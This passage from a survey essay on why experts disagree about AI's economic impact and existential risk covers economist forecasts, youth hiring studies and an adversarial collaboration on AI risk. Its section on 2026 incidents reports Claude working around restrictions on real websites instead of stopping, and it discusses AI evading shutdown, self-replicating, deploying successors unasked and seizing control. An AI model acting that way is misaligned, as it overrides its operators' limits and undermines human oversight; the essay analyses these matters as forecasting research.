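Their worked example has two forecasters, whom we can call Ana and Ben. Ana gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

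Pooling their views means picking one of them at random, then a scenario using that person's probabilities, then a growth rate from that person's forecast for that scenario. This produces the rapid scenario 25% of the time. Ana supplies 80% of the rapid cases because she thinks the scenario is four times as likely as Ben does, so mean growth in those cases is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. She supplies only 40% of the other cases, where mean growth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The two means differ by 5.36 points, or 28.7 when squared.

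The total variance then has four components:

- Uncertainty within a scenario, because neither of them knows exactly how fast the economy would grow: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
- Disagreement within a scenario, because they expect different growth even when they suppose the same AI. Their expectations have a variance of 0.64 in the rapid scenario and 0.04 otherwise, and 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
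- Uncertainty about the scenario, because neither knows which one will happen. For someone who gives the rapid scenario a probability *p*, this is *p* × (1 − *p*) times the squared gap. Averaged over Ana and Ben, it is 0.165 × 28.7 = 4.74.
- Disagreement about the scenario, because one says 40% and the other 10%. Those two probabilities have a variance of 0.0225, and 0.0225 × 28.7 = 0.65.

The total is 6.05. The table gives each component as a share of the total, beside the economists' real figures.

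| Component | Ana and Ben | Economists, GDP growth in 2030 | Economists, labour-force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The method can detect disagreement that is mainly about AI, as it does with Ana and Ben, but the economists disagree mainly about what would happen to the economy in a given scenario. For growth in 2030, their disagreement within scenarios is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will happen, and for labour-force participation in 2050 it is about 200 times as large. The AI experts show the same pattern. For participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios makes up 61.7% of their total variance, and disagreement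 about which scenario will happen makes up 0.7%.

The bottom two rows together attribute 5% of the variance in growth forecasts to AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that 5% reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists. Two economists who both gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance would produce this kind of variance without disagreeing at all. Uncertainty also accounts for more than four fifths of the total variance in the growth forecasts, which would remain if the economists stopped disagreeing but each stayed as unsure as before.

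Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect even the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. In a second panel, surveyed in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5%.

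### Could the dispute be about AI after all?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion, and Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought that forecasters mostly agreed about AI's current economic impact, how fast it would spread, and how well its services could replace human ones, but disagreed about how fast its capabilities would improve. If he is right, the third premise is well supported, because the arrival of those capabilities would settle most of the dispute.

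Karger and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. One is that each scenario bundles together many abilities, from writing books to washing dishes. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may therefore be picturing different machines, and the calculation would count their disagreement about AI as one about the economy. To overturn the result for 2030 growth, such differences would have to explain about half of the 16.1%. That seems unlikely, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining better software and clumsier robots.

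The categories are also coarse, so one person may picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid while another pictures AI far beyond that. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides a further disagreement about AI, but probably a small one. The median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, and a rough calculation suggests that counting this as disagreement about AI would shift only one or two of the 16 points.

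The coarseness of the scenarios is a bigger problem for the 2050 figures, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. An economist who expects few people to be working in 2050 may be assuming much better AI by then, so some of the 39.7% surely reflects disagreement about capabilities. The 2030 figures are better evidence that the dispute is about economics.

Anchoring may also be a problem, because the survey's prominent display of historical data could have pulled everyone's forecasts towards the past. Disagreement about the scenario depends on the squared gap between the scenarios' means, so if people had expected the rapid scenario to add twice as much growth, that component would have been four times as large. But the gap would have to be about seven times as large, other things being equal, for disagreement about AI to match disagreement about the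 economy. Anchoring alone probably didn't have that large an effect.

But some people in the AI industry do expect growth that fast, and the survey included few of them. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished. They also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. The result therefore supports a claim only about mainstream economists and fairly moderate AI experts, which is its most serious limit. Cunningham could still be right about the argument between those economists and people who expect explosive growth.

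A small survey from 2025 suggests that the same people can have both kinds of dispute. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. Tripling meant making as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

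The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so this capability was close to being a crux for the superforecasters. Assuming a high score on a test of day-long research tasks changed the forecasts much less, because many people in both groups already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

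The same people also forecast how a tripling of AI progress would affect the world. They considered four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. When asked to suppose that progress had tripled, or even sped up tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' stayed very low. The experts generally thought that a tripling implied AGI, and that AGI would cause enormous changes. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have these effects because of physical limits and human intervention. The survey had only 18 participants, but it suggests that the two groups could agree that progress had sped up and still disagree about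 the consequences.

### Young workers and the effects so far

For several years, firms have been able to buy AI that writes code and answers customers, so economists can also look for effects that have already happened. Young people are a natural group to study first, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone.

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, which is roughly how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

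Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in the data up to July 2025. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

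Two patterns make AI a plausible cause. The falls in young workers' employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and don't appear where they use it as a helper. Older workers haven't seen the same falls, as they should have if these industries were simply in trouble. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap between younger and older workers.

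One reason for caution is that the occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates. In one version of the analysis, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education halves this difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

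The adjustment removes a distortion if the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The trends had also diverged before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP records than in national surveys.

In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also compared occupations by exposure, and then compared firms. The study, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in the exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the difference at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts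 a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts have also been ending, and firms that use AI intensively do not clearly employ fewer people overall than other firms.

Comparing firms comes closer to testing the effect of AI itself, because if AI were cutting jobs, you might expect to see the cuts first at the firms that use it most. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues discuss, also found a decline among young workers that was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI.

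Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that even this test has problems, because firms don't adopt AI at random. A growing firm may be more likely to buy AI, and its growth could hide any jobs the AI replaces. A firm that hasn't bought AI may still stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon.

Remote work is another possible cause. Many exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home, a link that *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) makes using the French figures. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, which is plausible because beginners are harder to train remotely. But in the American data, adjusting for remote work alone narrows the 18-point gap only to about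 15 points, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. That doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

These findings are compatible, since hiring could be weak everywhere while AI makes it somewhat worse for young people in certain American offices. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make modest use of it. It adds that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies made for other reasons. So economists can agree on what AI can do and on how many young people have jobs, and still disagree about whether AI affected that number.

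### Three assumptions to test now

Anton Shenk thinks better use of existing data could narrow the dispute about growth. In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), he collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. They range from 0.1% to 30%, a difference that would be worth almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035. He traces the disagreement to three assumptions and suggests how to check each.

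Economists disagree first about whether hard tasks will keep resisting automation. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years. He thinks AI learns tasks with a clear measure of success, such as calculating a tax return, but struggles with those that lack one, such as teaching a class of teenagers. The economist Anton Korinek, whose scenarios go as high as 18% growth a year, thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and AI will keep mastering harder ones. The gap between these figures is much wider than the 25-fold difference Shenk reports, because he compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate.

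Shenk would test this with wages. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses and teachers holds up, Acemoglu is probably right. If, as AI spreads, pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, the evidence favours Korinek. But wages may respond late or not at all. In the ADP data, firms changed how many young people they employed but did not change base pay, so wage data alone would not have shown the 19% gap.

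Shenk's second assumption is about institutions. Forecasters at the OECD expect regulation, licensing and liability to hold AI back, whereas those at Goldman Sachs expect investors to pay for whatever works. Shenk would watch whether adoption speeds up in regulated fields such as health care. But a better test would measure what firms achieve with AI, not just how many use it. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, with limited gains so far.

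The third is whether AI can automate innovation. Earlier technologies such as electricity made countries permanently richer, but growth eventually returned to its usual rate because people still had to come up with the next ideas. If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the population, and growth could keep accelerating unless the difficulty of finding good ideas grows even faster than the number of researchers. Shenk would look for research output that rises with computing power instead of with the number of scientists.

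In May 2026, Shenk judged that the sceptics were ahead on all three. That judgement already looks dated on innovation, because the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem clearly show computing power doing the work of mathematicians. Drug development would be stronger evidence about the economy, however, because it needs laboratories and clinical trials, which mathematics does not.

Shenk's account also gives Cunningham some support, because whether AI can do hard tasks and whether it can do research are largely questions about capability, which new systems could settle. Only the assumption about institutions is purely about the economy. Karger's economists disagreed over a much narrower range of growth rates, where institutions and the pace of adoption matter more. A system that could do any research project would probably narrow the disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek. Two economists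 who expect 2.5% and 3.5% growth might still disagree about matters such as hospitals and planning permission.

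## What a new capability shows about risk

People disagree much more about whether AI will end civilisation than economists do about whether growth will be 2.5% or 3.5%. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that Hadshar describes. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed its forecasts much during months of argument, although the two often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

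That is a problem for the convergence argument's third premise, that a capability's arrival bears on what the experts dispute. If two people expect the same capabilities and still disagree about the danger, the arrival of those capabilities on schedule is unlikely to settle their disagreement. In April and May 2023 the institute brought some of the tournament's participants together with people more worried about AI and asked them to work out what would change their minds.

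### Eight weeks of trying to agree

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each of their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general.

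All 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met opponents on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

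| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' forecasts still didn't overlap at the end, and much of the change in them had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. One sceptic's forecast rose because the original contained a typing error. Another, reasoning much as Carlsmith does about predictable updating, saw perhaps a 50% chance that their forecast would change over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that it must already be too low and proposed multiplying it by ten, from one in 100 million to one in ten million.

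Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

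Their first score, the value of information, measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. In one of their examples, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, she will put the risk at 28%. If it doesn't, she must drop to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. The size of each move is:

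D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

With base-10 logarithms, the move up to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and the move down to 15.7% has a size of 0.0027. Their average, weighted by how likely she thinks each move is, is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. A question whose answer settled whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this question is worth about 2% as much. That made it about as good as the concerned group's better questions. The researchers used logarithms because doubling a very low forecast, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%, is an important change even though it adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

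The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer. In an almost perfect case, one person puts the risk at 1% and another puts it at 40%, only because the first sees a 1% chance of explosive economic growth by 2030 and the second sees a 44% chance. Both would put the risk at 90% if the growth came and below 1% if it didn't, so either outcome would close almost all of the 39-point gap. Anyone who believes the convergence argument about AI risk assumes that the real dispute looks something like this.

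### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. Counting two versions of the question, this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

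| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers used a compromise between their odds, a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, which is about one point, or nearly 5%, less than before. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

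If the evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen by almost eight points. The question narrows the gap on average only because both think the finding is unlikely, and Yael would become slightly less concerned if 2030 came without it. The same is true of the groups. Without the finding, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 22.8%.

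The sceptics had said that theoretical arguments didn't impress them but that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. Their forecasts were consistent with this. If evaluators made the finding, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A tenfold increase is a serious response to evidence, but it would still leave the sceptics about 24 percentage points below the concerned group. They also thought the finding had only a 1% chance of happening, and someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%.

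The researchers suggest other reasons for the weak cruxes. 2030 is a long way from 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. It would also be odd for one question to settle such a large dispute, because people who knew of it would probably disagree less already. Participants may also have pictured different events. If the question was about an AI resisting being shut down, a worried person might imagine it holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a program that technically meets the criteria and alarms nobody. They would then give different answers even if they would react the same way to the same event.

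### Capabilities that hardly mattered

Most of the questions about what AI could do were even weaker cruxes. The table shows each group's median probability that an event would happen by 2030, and its median estimate of the risk if it did. The initial median risk estimates were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
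|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI writes better AI and deploys it, unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
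| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Experts widely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

One of these events has happened. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped solve two of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems covered by the mathematics question. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but neither had expected it to change their view of the danger much. The median sceptic expected to stay close to 0.1%, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened. Christiano, by contrast, became much more alarmed in response to the mathematical results of 2026. He may have been responding to how many results came so quickly, which the question didn't cover, or people may be poor at predicting how they will react to a result.

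The study contains some evidence for the second explanation. Concerned participants said that new AI regulation would make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts during the project because politicians had started taking AI risk seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues call this inconsistent. The conditional forecasts are therefore better evidence of what people thought in 2023 than of what they will do when an event happens.

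Both groups also expected very capable AI. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Because they already expected it so strongly, its arrival could hardly change their risk estimates. A sceptic's estimate could rise from 0.12% to 0.13%, and a concerned participant's from 20% to about 23%. Powerful AI that came decades early could change their estimates more, because the timing would surprise them and leave more years before 2100 for something to go wrong.

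The groups did disagree sharply about one economic question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Although this was also the most informative question for the concerned group, learning the answer would probably have pushed the two groups further apart overall. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought nobody could get so much useful work out of AI without having it under control. Among the concerned, the second view was slightly more common than the first, and six of them would have found the growth reassuring.

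None of this means that experts think capability is irrelevant to danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, this time meaning the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did so for slow and rapid scenarios much like those in the survey of economists. These are the medians from the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026:

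| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thinks rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely this century. The median expert also attributes about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that size to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The third premise is therefore true in the weak sense that news about capabilities should change people's estimates of the danger.

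News of a new capability won't necessarily bring experts' risk estimates closer together, because two people who both multiply their estimates by five can end up further apart. The panel's medians also don't show how far its members disagree within either scenario.

### Four explanations for the gap

If capabilities explain so little of the disagreement, something else must explain the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possibilities.

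The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the groups hadn't listened to each other. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested this, and the long hours and video calls of 2023 were partly a response. In a survey at the end, members of each group summarised the other side's best arguments, mostly in terms the other side would have recognised. The researchers count this as evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

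That omission matters because the two groups calculated risk differently. Sceptics tended to ask what would have to go wrong, which one concerned participant called "default-success" reasoning. If a catastrophe needs four things to happen, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. Concerned participants tended to ask what would have to go right, which the same participant called "default-failure" reasoning. If survival needs three things, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 73% and the risk is 27%. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, even though no single step looks extreme. If a new capability made one of the sceptic's four steps certain, the risk would still be only 0.8%.

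The second possibility is that the groups expected different things by 2030. They did on some questions, but the weak cruxes show that these differences explained little of the gap. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, which might change their views more than any single event would.

The evidence was much better for the third hypothesis, that the groups expected different things in the long run. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected that even after AI could do 95% of important tasks, a long tail of others would still need people, and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely,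 compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Over a thousand years, the two groups disagreed much less. They considered a broader set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making life miserable for the typical person. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen in that time, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. So the sceptics were not especially confident that AI would turn out well, and one of them described a 1% risk of catastrophe as high. The agreement is limited, though, because the list mixes extinction with outcomes that humanity could recover from.

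Timing can't fully explain the disagreement either. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among sceptics. Concerned participants thought that AI with almost any ambitious goal would seek resources and try to stop people interfering, so it could kill them as a means to its goal or as a side effect. Sceptics thought that the possible goals were so varied that there was no good reason to expect the deadly ones. They also argued that violence has serious drawbacks, that AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values, and that killing everyone is hard. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap, because the medians for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

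Finally, the groups may have differed over how to think about the future in general. Both said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years was about to die out. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans could live safely alongside something much smarter, given how bad the arrival of humans had been for other large mammals. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and cited earlier technological scares such as the year-2000 computer problem, while concerned participants thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new.

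It isn't clear that this is a difference of worldview. Another reader of the institute's summary objected that it would be one only if the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they might just be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. A third reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. The study covered only AI, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

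Each group trusted people like themselves. For each, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether such people would change their minds. The concerned group would have been much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. One sceptic said of those researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". Christiano, one of the five, had become more worried by November 2026, which should matter a good deal to someone like Yael and hardly at all to someone like Blake.

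### Reading the incidents of 2026

The sceptics of 2023 wanted demonstrations, and several events in 2026 might qualify. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

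A concerned reader will notice that Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle, roughly as the theory about ambitious goals predicts, and may think the harm was small only because the system wasn't yet capable of more. Sceptics will notice that Claude was trying to finish its assigned task, with no sign of wanting power for itself, and that the company found the problem and changed its procedures. LeCun said much the same about earlier episodes. Both readings fit the report. Choosing between them requires knowing whether more capable systems work around restrictions more or less often when they have more to gain. You can't learn this from a list of past incidents.

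The second event was a test of ability. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, in every run that they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is still strong evidence that such systems have a serious capability. But because the testers had told the models to attack, it is very weak evidence about what such a system would choose to do.

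A sceptic who responds this way isn't necessarily making excuses. In 2023, before there was any result to explain away, one sceptic explained why even the METR finding might not worry him much. He said the abilities might be barely adequate, might never appear outside a test, and needn't lead to any harm, and that the finding would probably make people strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants agreed with part of this reasoning, because evaluators who catch a dangerous ability early are doing their job.

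The forecasters on the 2026 panel disagreed in a similar way about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release. They were estimating when the United States, the UK or the European Union would first block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected a block soon took Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to justify one. Those who expected a longer wait argued that governments don't need to step in if companies hold models back voluntarily.

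### Why quiet years prove little

Sceptics can also point out that capabilities have grown enormously since 2022 without a catastrophe. Each safe year is evidence against forecasts of catastrophe, but for most of those forecasts it is very weak evidence.

The panel's medians can show how weak a new capability is as evidence about risk. Suppose a low-risk view has the panel's slow-progress figures, a high-risk view has its rapid-progress figures, and someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely.

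| No catastrophe by | Chance of this on the low-risk view | Chance of this on the high-risk view | Credence in the high-risk view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99.92% | 99% | 49.8% |
| 2050 | 99% | 95% | 49.0% |
| 2100 | 98% | 90% | 47.9% |

If no catastrophe happened by 2030, this person's credence in the high-risk view would fall by a fifth of a percentage point. Under both views, a catastrophe in the next few years is very unlikely, so its absence is little evidence for either. Even a whole century without one would be weak evidence, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is still 90% under the high-risk view.

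Forecasts of high risk soon are easier to test. Christiano thought that three years of development at full speed would carry about an even chance of an AI takeover. Suppose someone gives equal credence to his view and to the view that a takeover is almost impossible. If three years pass at full speed without a takeover, their credence in his view should fall from 50% to about 33%. But his forecast assumes full speed, so if governments slow development down, as he hopes, the absence of a takeover will be little evidence against it.

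Some observations can tell us more about risk than the mere absence of disaster. One concerned participant said they would lower their risk estimate to perhaps 25% if humanity got through a year of 15% growth, which to them meant that superintelligence existed and hadn't killed everyone. Surviving such a year would test their theory in a way that a safe year with weak AI doesn't. The questions that resolve in 2030 may also help indirectly, because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risk.

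### Waiting for the fire alarm

If neither incidents nor quiet years settle the matter, people may be waiting for a decisive sign that never comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligent AI, argued this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a psychology experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. Of the participants seated with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

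On Yudkowsky's account, people in the smoky room see that everyone else looks calm, so they stay calm too for fear of looking foolish. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thought there would be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no agreed signal that would make it respectable to worry.

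Yudkowsky didn't expect experts to give a clear warning that advanced AI was near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he built the first reactor three years later. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong about it, their calm isn't much evidence that it is far away. Yudkowsky concluded that people who say they will act once the signs are clear should say which signs they mean, because otherwise they will probably explain each one away.

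The researcher Katja Grace replied in 2021 with *Beyond fire alarms*, arguing that the fire alarm is a misleading model for how the public comes to take a risk seriously. In her view, few large dangers have an alarm, yet people still act on some of them as evidence builds up and they discuss it. She also thought that groups can become less inhibited without an alarm, for example if their members make it normal to voice a worry early. On this view, the lack of one decisive signal is not a reason to expect people to do nothing.

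The 2023 study partly supports both Grace and Yudkowsky. The concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so partly because society had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they expected, which is the kind of gradual response Grace had in mind. The sceptics also named signs in advance and attached numbers to them, which Yudkowsky doubted people would do. But both groups said they would learn most from seeing their own peers change their minds, much like the people in the room full of smoke. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers as a source of information more than following the crowd. That may be reasonable for each person, but a group can still be slow to act if its members are all waiting for each other.

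Even a disaster might not make experts more worried about existential catastrophe. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some panel members expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The participants in 2023 had considered a worse scenario, in which two AI disasters happened within three years and the second was much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was lower than the group's original estimate. One of them said 90% and another said 6%.

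## How experts revise or defend failed predictions

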